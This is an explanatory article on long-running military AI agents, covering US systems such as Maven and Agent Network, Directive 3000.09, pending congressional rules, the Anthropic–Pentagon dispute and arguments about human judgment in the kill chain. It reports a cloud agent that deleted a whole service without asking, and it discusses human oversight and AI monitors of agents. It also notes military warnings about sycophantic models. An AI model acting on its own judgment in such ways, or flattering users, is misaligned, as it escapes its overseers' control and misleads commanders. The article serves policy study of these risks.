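# Human control, accountability and escalation thresholds for long-running military AI agents

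## What military AI agents are and how they are used

A military AI agent is a software system that takes a goal in plain language, plans steps towards it, and carries them out through other systems such as databases, sensors and message networks. After each step, it uses the result to choose the next. A simple agent finishes in seconds, but in a long-horizon operation an agent works on a task for hours or days, through many steps that depend on one another, with human direction only at intervals.

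Armed forces adopted AI agents quickly. In October 2024 two American officers, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, were still urging the Pentagon to begin experiments. They argued in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* that agents could weigh more planning factors than a human staff alone, and could then write the orders once a commander had picked a plan, saving hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle. By mid-2025 the Pentagon had a roughly similar project, Thunderforge, with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. A year later it launched a network of agents for battle management and targeting.

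Military AI agents are appealing because they work quickly and reduce the need for staff. The difficulty is that officers whom a commander could question used to do the work between an order and its result, and software now does some of it.

### The parts of an agent

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the agent and the deployed system, which people confuse in everyday talk. The model is the AI system that interprets text and picks the next action. The agent is the model plus the components that engineers build around it. The deployed system is a set of agents together with the people who use them and their organisation. Most of what matters for control happens outside the model, so the components around it are worth examining one by one.

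The model is usually a large language model, the kind used in chatbots. By itself, it only receives text, and often images, and returns text.

Tools turn that text into action. When the model's output contains a request in the right format, such as to search a database or point a camera, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. The tools available to an agent limit what it can do. For example, an agent that can only read a radar feed cannot move an aircraft unless it is given another tool, such as one that sends tasking messages to a drone squadron.

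An agent's memory holds the working material of the current session, along with notes and records that remain after the session ends and pass from one shift of operators to the next. Because these records affect what the agent does later, it may behave differently in its third week of service than it did in testing, even though nobody has changed its code.

The control loop, or orchestrator, is a program that gives the model the goal, the relevant memory and the latest results, runs whatever step the model returns, stores the outcome and calls the model again. It repeats this until the goal is met, time runs out or a human stops it. It can split a job among subagents, which are further instances of the system. Subagents often report back in ordinary prose, so other agents use their wording as evidence.

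A chatbot that gives a single answer goes through this loop once and then waits. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, illustrates the difference with a holiday in Italy. A chatbot suggests the best season to go, while an agent books the flights, reserves the hotel and adjusts the itinerary.

A pre-programmed drone also acts on the world, and it may correct for wind or fly home when it loses its radio link, but its makers and operators settled the list of things it can do before take-off. Nobody can write out such a list for an agent, because it works out new actions as it reasons about its goal. In a civilian case described in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026), an Amazon Web Services agent assigned to upgrade a software service reportedly deleted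 the whole service in order to rebuild it, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage. The agent had permission to delete the service, but nobody had anticipated that it would.

Agency comes in degrees, and the label is loose. Many products that armed forces now call agents sit close to the chatbot end.

### Command and control, the kill chain and the loop

Command and control is how commanders understand a situation, decide what to do, give orders and check that their forces carry them out. Command sets the intent and starting conditions, while control makes adjustments as the situation changes. An agent that redirects a patrol aircraft because a ship has changed course is exercising control, and it may do so without a new order.

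Much of the military demand for speed goes back to the American strategist John Boyd's observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop, in which the side that completes the loop faster gains the advantage. Richard and colleagues accept the loop as a natural way to think about where agents fit, but point out that it describes a single decision-maker and leaves out who has authority to do what. They borrow a fuller description from earlier command research, which covers who decides, who exchanges information with whom, and who knows what. An agent changes all three, often without any explicit decision by the organisation. For instance, an agent that chooses which sources to query shares in the decision, because the commander reasons from what it returns.

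The kill chain is the sequence from finding and identifying a target to striking it and assessing the result. Software can be used at any step, and it is usually classified by which steps it takes over. Decision support supplies information or options while a human takes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Different rules apply to the two categories, but the distinction is less clear in practice because a decision-support system can find and identify the target, choose the aircraft and fill in the order, leaving a human only to approve it.

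A person is "in the loop" when the system waits for their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. For example, a ship's crew is on the loop when it watches guns that it has switched to firing automatically at incoming missiles. Both terms fit a single act, such as a shot, better than they fit an agent's work, because a three-day task may contain thousands of steps, with a human approving the last one and not supervising the rest.

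### What the United States has fielded

American practice centres on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. That project began in 2017 with a narrow problem. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the congressional testimony of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes analysts spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and remains the main contractor.

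*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of Maven, which puts the steps of the kill chain on one screen. Officers previously used eight or nine separate systems for this work. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents; US Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in the imagery with a yellow box, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. When a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks the available strike assets by comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same feeds.

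An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people, compared with the more than 2,000 the earlier cell had drawn on. This result gives little idea of how often the smaller cell would pick a wrong target in a war. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command had the system. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that its users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and that in this period it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran.

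Most of Maven is not an agent in the sense used here, because its detection models and ranking algorithm each perform a set function when a user or data feed triggers them. The agents are a newer layer on top. CSIS describes Maven Agent Studio, a tool that gives users interactive assistants with access to the organisation's data and tools. It also describes a demonstration in which an agent took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

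Anthropic's model Claude has supplied the language ability behind this layer, but the arrangement broke down over the question of delegation. The company refused to drop contract terms barring Claude's use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal in August 2026. For a time, a supplier's terms of service were therefore one of the working limits on what these agents might do.

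The best public example of such software at work over a long period is a modest one from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how, during the war with Iran, engineers on the operations floor built a bot that reviewed 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows in Maven. Each morning the commander asked what had happened since the day before and received a summary of movements and delays in about 15 seconds. Four or five people used to spend hours on the same job. As described, the bot doesn't move aircraft or give orders, but the commander's understanding of the previous day now depends on what the software counts as late and what it leaves out.

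The most numerous agents do office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 and later added Agent Designer, a tool that lets staff who cannot program create an agent by describing a task. Breaking Defense reported that by mid-April 2026, staff had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and used them 1.1 million times. That is an average of about eleven uses per agent, so many must have been tried a few times and dropped. Popular agents draft after-action reports and estimates of what an operation would require, for humans to review.

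Other counts differ. Stanley told Congress in May that more than 60,000 agents had been "deployed". Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page Google sponsored in November, put the number above half a million. Nobody has published a common definition, so the figures are better evidence of enthusiasm than of growth.

These agents handle only unclassified material. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official's plan to extend the frontier models the agents run on, the most capable commercial ones, to the secret and top-secret networks.

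### What the United States has announced

Agent Network is the programme that would bring agents into the kill chain. It first appeared in January 2026 in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Defense Department). The document gave the programme's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

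The Department of War launched Agent Network in June, promising in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that its agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. The programme builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software for coordinating many agents at once from Lumbra, a company led by military and intelligence veterans. The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

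In the history on its website, the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, describes a phased programme that starts with a framework for agents and deploys "initial targeting agents within the first year". Perez, of the trade outlet MeriTalk, likewise reported that the effort would start with military decision-making and predictive targeting. The programme's launch and these accounts do not establish whether any targeting agent was in use by the end of 2026.

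The January and June descriptions can both be true, because a system can take part in every step of the kill chain and still count as decision support if it leaves target selection and the strike to a human. But that classification depends heavily on what "autonomously" means. If agents scan thousands of reports and offer three options, the commander chooses among those three and does not see what the agents left out.

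Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model can perform only so much computation for each piece of text it produces, so it must go wrong on tasks that need more. An agent avoids much of that limit because it works in many steps and can hand calculations to ordinary software. A second doubt seems more serious because it comes from insiders.

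(Correction: that last sentence should read "The other doubt is the heavier one, because it comes from inside.")

A defence intelligence security official not directly involved in the programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The outlet reported that governing all the agents will be nearly impossible.

Two other efforts are at an earlier stage. US European Command is still developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative, according to Stanley's testimony. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team of agents.

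The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed on 30 September 2026, would focus on drones rather than on AI agents in general. Its mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets targets of 7 January for a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass.

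### Other armed forces

China's programmes are secret, and outsiders learn about them from procurement records and military journals. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two US congressional committees, which found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had sought servers able to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and had explored AI agents on isolated internal networks. Seeking servers does not show that the PLA has fielded an agent, and the committees were arguing for restrictions on Chinese AI.

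Chinese military journals discuss proposed uses of AI. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg reporting, quotes a Chinese major general who wants algorithms to draw up optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. The PLA's own newspaper is more cautious and has warned about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026).

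NATO allies use Maven, according to CSIS. Farnell and Coffey noted that as early as 2024, *Time* magazine credited Palantir's software with most of the targeting in Ukraine. Israel's army has used software in Gaza that recommends targets for officers to approve, and both Russia and Ukraine fly drones that can stay on a target through the final approach when jamming cuts the radio link. The software supports human decisions, and the drones automate one narrow function. None of these systems takes a broad goal in plain language and works out for itself what to do over several days.

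### One order over 72 hours

In an invented example, a naval staff types an instruction telling an agent to keep watch on a strait for 72 hours and warn of any move to close it. The example resembles a scenario in Richard and colleagues' paper, in which an agent maintains the shared picture of a sea area for a group of warships.

The agent first breaks the order into sub-goals. It must learn what normal traffic looks like, list the ways someone could close the strait (mines, missile batteries on the shore, patrol boats that stop merchant ships), choose warning signs for each, and find a sensor that could detect each sign. The order did not define "a move to close it", so the agent's list becomes the working definition unless an officer reviews it.

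In the following hours, the agent collects ship transponder signals and coastal radar data, requests satellite images, and stores a baseline in memory. At hour 20, three vessels near the northern shore switch off their transponders. The agent compares the sources that could explain this, gives up a satellite pass over a southern port, and asks for a drone to fly closer to the northern coast. If the agent's tools let it task the drone directly, the drone goes; otherwise, an officer receives the request with a short reason. By then a new watch is on duty, which can see the current picture but knows little about how the plan has changed.

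At hour 40, a subagent that tracks small craft reports that the fishing boats have stayed in port. The control loop passes the report to the model, which connects it with the silent vessels and writes "possible preparation for minelaying" into memory. The boats may have stayed in because of a local holiday. But the note is now part of the input to every later step, and the agent moves more sensors north to look for mines, leaving the south thinly covered. At hour 41, it warns the commander and offers options, including sending minehunters forward. The commander makes the formal decision but has a few minutes to review forty hours of the agent's work.

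In this example, no weapon has fired, and a human has approved the one step that looks military. It still raises three questions central to this subject. The first is who controls the agent, if it decided what the order meant at the start and moved the sensors during a change of watch. The second is who is accountable for a false warning when no officer made the mistake that produced it. The third is what the agent may set off if the government on the northern shore sees a drone come closer and minehunters follow, and takes both for a commander's deliberate decision.

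## What current rules require of the humans in charge

No treaty in force specifically addresses AI agents, so an officer who fields the agent watching the strait has to work from older rules. Lawyers wrote most of these rules for people who fire weapons, but the officer must apply them to software that mostly reads, plans and moves sensors. The rules fit best at the moment of attack and get vaguer the earlier the step.

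### The law of war

Anyone who attacks in war has three basic duties. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution means taking practical steps such as checking the target, choosing weapons that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. The fullest written version of these duties is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it but accepts the basic duties as customary law, which binds every state.

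The protocol's article on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. If an agent does the planning, the duty stays with the officers who use the plan, and they must do everything feasible to verify the target. What is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. A commander could argue that there were only a few minutes to check the target, but that argument is weaker if the commander also chose the system that had worked alone for the previous forty hours.

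The duty to call off a mistaken attack lasts as long as anyone can still stop the attack. An officer who approves a strike therefore needs some way to learn if the agent later finds evidence against its own report.

A broader duty of "constant care" to spare civilians covers military operations in general, so it applies when an agent routes convoys or moves surveillance away from a town. But all these duties apply only in an armed conflict, and the agent in the strait works in a tense peace. Until someone uses force, the main limits on what it may do are its commander's orders, the rules of engagement and the general ban on force in the UN Charter. A false warning could do great damage at that stage, before the wartime duties apply.

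States that have joined the protocol must also review each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy. These reviews suit a missile, whose design stays fairly stable after purchase, better than they suit an agent. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, tools and memory, and the supplier may replace the model several times a year. Governments haven't agreed on whether software that only recommends targets needs a review. There is a good case that it does when a force relies on it to choose whom to attack, since the software is then part of the force's method of warfare.

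### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It is department policy rather than a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even if a person supervises and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out, rank them and choose when to fire.

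A proposed autonomous weapon normally goes through two senior reviews, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI commentary on the annual defence bill. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences, such as a ship's guns against incoming missiles, do not need the reviews.

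The directive requires all these weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it contains no test for "appropriate". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that the phrase requires human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but not manual control of the weapon. A person may assess the surroundings, decide to deploy a weapon and then leave it to operate autonomously.

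The flexibility is useful because a gun that must stop a missile within seconds and a drone that searches a road for hours need different kinds of human involvement. Any fixed number of seconds or approvals would be wrong for one of them. But the flexibility also means that an officer can't tell in advance what would count as too little judgment, and an investigator has no clear standard to apply afterwards.

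An agent that only proposes targets may never go to senior review. The directive covers weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. An agent that reads intelligence and sends an officer a list of targets has no munition. If the officer then picks a target for a missile, the missile is at most semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target. Neither the agent nor the missile goes to senior review, even if the agent discarded 990 of 1,000 candidates before the officer saw any and the officer considered the choice only briefly. If the same agent also has a tool to send the firing order itself, without the officer's approval, the combination meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

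One argument for drawing the line there is that otherwise three of the Pentagon's most senior officials might have to review every search tool in an intelligence cell. Some members of Congress would move it. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers weapons that "identify, select, or engage" targets, so a weapon that only identifies targets would be covered. Another Senate bill, S. 4656 (text on GovInfo), keeps the narrower "select and engage". But Schiff's bill still applies only to weapons, so separate planning software could fall outside it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of any agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap and argues for updating the definitions.

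### What Congress has required, and what the Senate committee proposed

So far Congress has mostly demanded information. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify the committees within 30 days of a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to tell the committees when a waiver runs past its expected end.

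The defence act for fiscal 2026 also ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027. The first assessments of major systems are due in January 2028. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year, which would include Maven as a whole but could exclude a specialised agent used by a 20-person targeting cell.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Several Democrats had introduced proposals that month, including Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Kelly had added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*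 (2026) traces most of the committee's language to a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft.

The committee kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" but attached duties to it:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the system.
- They must have a method of intervening or of terminating its operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control.
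- The system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data.
- It must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must run an incident repository that tracks failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI and autonomous systems may not make any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

An investigator could check whether these duties were met. It is easy to establish whether a stop control works or a log is missing. It is harder to judge whether monitoring data is "adequate", because a screen might show everything an agent does and still be useless to an officer watching thirty agents at once.

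The record of target selection may be the hardest requirement for an agent to meet. Engineers can rerun a formula that ranks aircraft by distance and fuel, but a language model's stated reasons for its choice may not match the computation that produced it. The log would therefore also need the inputs, the tool calls and the model version.

The committee would also turn the directive's review process into law and have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft still urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technologies.

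Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists AI agents and human oversight of force in separate sections. Its contents list includes one section on an "ecosystem" for using agents "at scale and speed" and another on security standards for them. Human oversight of force comes eleven sections later. Judging by the titles, the committee treated agents mainly as software to spread and secure, and autonomous weapons as the area where human judgment matters, although an agent that plans strikes belongs under both headings.

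The House took a lighter approach. Its draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. But the House was more exact about accountability, and would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating such use of force". For an agent that works through several changes of watch, these might be three different people.

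Basumallik and colleagues warn that detailed rules may become outdated, and suggest that they expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them. They also note that the Senate draft does not directly address the existing waiver. If it survives, the deputy secretary could waive the reviews in the kind of emergency that makes a fast agent attractive.

None of the Senate text was law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that on 14 July a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its version that month by 216 to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

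A new House bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, followed on 8 December. It comes with a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that negotiators from the two chambers have agreed on the text. Negotiators often drop or soften what one committee wrote in the summer, so the June wording does not show what the Pentagon will have to do. Until the president signs a final bill, the Senate's list does not bind an officer fielding an agent.

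### Orders to move faster

Meanwhile, the executive branch was pressing for speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which also announced Agent Network, contains the line "speed wins". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend. That statement does not cancel Directive 3000.09 or the law of war, but programme managers can infer from it that the leadership would rather forgive imperfect alignment than delay.

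On 5 June, five days before the Senate committee finished its draft, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) described it as directing the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gave them 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers.

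Under the same memorandum, Hegseth had to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and must review it every year after that. The stated aims include AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". An annual review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly. The order could produce clearer rules for agents, but it could also produce looser ones, because the memorandum gives far less detail than either chamber's bill about what the new policy must contain. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone who fields an agent should check which version of the directive applies.

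### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The January strategy also required officials to include permission for "any lawful use" in AI contracts. This conflicted with Anthropic's bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed for national defence but argued that current models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. The company did not object to military work in general, and Claude was already in use on classified networks.

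Pentagon officials replied that they had no plan to use Claude in either way but objected on principle. They argued that law and department policy already governed autonomous weapons, and that a private company should not be able to veto military operations that an elected government had lawfully ordered. They also worried that a commander might discover in the middle of a war that a supplier interpreted its terms differently.

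When the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation followed. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The wording it published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because that limit depends partly on department policy, the contract may permit more if the Pentagon relaxes Directive 3000.09, unless other terms tie the contract to the older version.

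The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should make the rules, because voters can't amend a company's terms of service and a competitor can offer weaker ones. But its position depended on existing rules being good enough. The main one relies on a phrase that nobody has clearly defined, while Anthropic's terms at least prohibited something specific.

The August court ruling against the Pentagon concerned the government's retaliation. A court can strike down a penalty without requiring the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, so the case leaves open whether suppliers will keep any say over how armed forces use their models.

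### The UN weapons talks

International negotiators have been unable to agree on a similar choice of words. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up an agreement.

Their draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons. "Judgment" is the American term, and a commander can exercise it before launch. Many governments and campaigners wanted "control" because it suggests that someone can still affect what happens after launch. "Context-appropriate" lets the required amount vary. The compromise kept both sides negotiating, but it is as vague as the American directive. The draft covers weapons that engage targets without human intervention, so an agent that only recommends targets would probably fall outside it.

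On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

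China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its narrow definition covered only weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped once launched, and few armed forces would want to buy those.

The agreement creates no new duty for anyone now deploying an agent. Even a binding treaty would apply only to states that joined it, and the countries with the most advanced programmes are among the least willing to join. Nonbinding rules might still matter, because armies that fight together often copy shared standards into their own procedures.

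### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to a clear rule on nuclear weapons. At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France and China) have publicly backed human control over their use. These pledges are political promises that differ in scope, and no inspector can look inside another country's command system to check them.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

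The word "informing" makes a large difference for agents. An agent might gather radar and satellite reports and write the warning a president reads. The narrower pledge allows this because the president still decides. The three-power wording also requires human involvement in producing the warning, if the warning is critical to the decision. The Senate committee's ban is closer to the narrower pledge. According to the Arms Control Association, it covers the decision to launch or detonate but not the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit in a separate bill.

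### Long tasks, new plans and chains of agents

These rules say very little about time. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or seek more input from the operator. The UN expert group's 2023 report also listed limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. Both provisions are useful models, but they apply to the weapon, and no comparable limit covers the two days an agent may spend deciding what the weapon should look for. There is also no general rule on when a commander's permission expires, or whether the officer who takes over the next watch must renew it.

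No rule identifies which of an agent's changes of plan need fresh approval, either. A legal review examines a system as its makers present it, and a commander approves a task as it looks at the start. At hour 20, the agent in the strait gave up a satellite pass in the south to look more closely at the north. An officer making the same change might have mentioned it to a superior. Pentagon policy calls for new testing when machine learning alters how a weapon operates. But an agent can change its behaviour by writing a note into its memory, without any change to the model, and it is doubtful that anyone would count this as an alteration. Some critics conclude that such agents cannot meet the existing rules at all.

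The directive is harder to apply when agents direct other agents. It defines an operator as a person, so if a planning agent picks a target and an armed drone attacks it with nobody in between, the arrangement is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review. But a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Suppose an officer approves an attack on "the minelaying boats north of the strait". One agent decides which boats fit the description, a second assigns a drone to each, and the drones attack. The officer has arguably selected a group, so no senior review is needed. But it is at least as reasonable to say that the first agent selected the targets, because it had to tell the minelaying boats from the fishing boats.

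## Deciding which tasks an agent may be given

An officer must first decide whether to give an agent a task at all. Critics argue that some tasks should never go to an agent, however well it performs. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) makes this case against language-model agents doing two jobs when lives depend on the result: data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture, and battle management, which assigns sensors, aircraft and weapons as a fight develops. She accepts that other uses of agents may be compatible with human control.

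### Davidovic's argument

In one of her examples, a commander thinks that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells an agent, in plain language, to work out which. Older software could look only for things that engineers had programmed or trained it to find. An agent can search every available feed, notice that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, name the most likely truck, and explain why.

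Davidovic identifies four features that make such an agent useful, and argues that each one also takes a judgment away from people:

- An agent has initiative. It chooses which sensor to use next, when the evidence is good enough and when to ask a human. In older systems, engineers fixed the points at which the software had to ask.
- It interprets. If a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy and an intercepted fuel request suggests some other number, the agent decides what the mismatch means. The user sees the answer but can't easily see how the model reached it.
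- It sets its own sub-goals and reorders them as the situation changes, so the model ends up restating what the commander wanted.
- Its memory changes. An agent that once misread a vehicle's colour in the shade of trees may accept a lower level of confidence next time. Two cases that look identical to an officer may then get different answers, and the officer can't tell whether the agent knew something extra or made a mistake.

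She says these features move "normative and epistemic authority" to the agent. By this she means the power to make choices that matter morally and legally, and the duty to form sound beliefs to base them on.

Governments and scholars want human judgment in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, human dignity and the ability to hold someone responsible. Davidovic's next premise is that, whatever the reason, a person's judgment must at least be a key part of both the explanation and the justification for what happened. It isn't enough that the strike would not have happened without somebody's approval.

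Data fusion often determines why a force hits one target and not another. If the commander accepts the agent's answer and attacks the other trucks, the patches of blue and the weight the agent gave them mostly explain why those trucks were chosen, while the commander's approval explains little. Davidovic concludes that agents fusing data in lethal settings cannot meet the UN draft's standard of human judgment and control.

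Her point about initiative is weaker than the rest. She argues that the model would have to interpret even an explicit rule about when to consult a human. This is true of a rule in the model's written instructions, but ordinary software outside the model can block a request until an officer approves it, however the model interprets the rule. Engineers can therefore remove much of an agent's initiative, but not its interpretation, which is the reason for using a language model.

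### Objections, and the problem of human staffs

One objection is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent, and many policy proposals count that judgment. Davidovic replies that it can be too far removed from the result to count. An agent that makes its own sub-goals and revises its plan from memory may produce results that neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain. Her reply is strongest for open-ended requests, because nobody will have tested the agent on blue clothing in trucks, whereas testers can measure how often a missile's seeker confuses a tank with a bus.

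Davidovic takes live oversight more seriously, and agrees that real oversight would satisfy at least some of the people who want human judgment. But she doubts that humans could provide it, because agents sort so much data in so many steps. Another AI system would have to watch the agent, and it would do its own interpreting. The human would then be judging whether the monitor works rather than whether there is a hostage in the truck, and she leaves open whether that would be enough. Her doubt seems too strong for small cases, since an officer with ten minutes and six trucks could look at the three camera images and then at the other feeds. She is probably right about cases with hundreds of feeds and no pause.

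Davidovic uses an example to answer the most familiar objection, that a human still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect has the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. Although the prosecutor signs the charge, the officer's choice of evidence explains why an innocent person ends up in court.

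This analogy is a problem for her because the police officer is human, and commanders have relied on human filters for as long as they have had staffs. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes Britain's air defences in the Second World War, when women in an underground "filter room" combined reports from radar operators. Commanders at headquarters launched fighters using the plots these women had verified, not the raw radar signals. If a filtered view makes a commander's decision meaningless, those commanders' decisions were meaningless too.

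This example doesn't undermine Davidovic's standard, which requires human judgment somewhere in the explanation, because the people in the filter room exercised plenty of it. But it means that the problem with agents can't be that a commander relies on a filter. When the filter is an agent, there is no longer a person behind it whom the commander can question and a court can punish. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) make a related point in *AI Command and Staff*, where they write that good staff officers "own" a problem because they know that soldiers' lives depend on their work. These are strong reasons to keep a human filter if the aim is responsibility or dignity, but weaker ones if the aim is safety, because a civilian in the wrong truck is no safer with a human filter that makes more mistakes.

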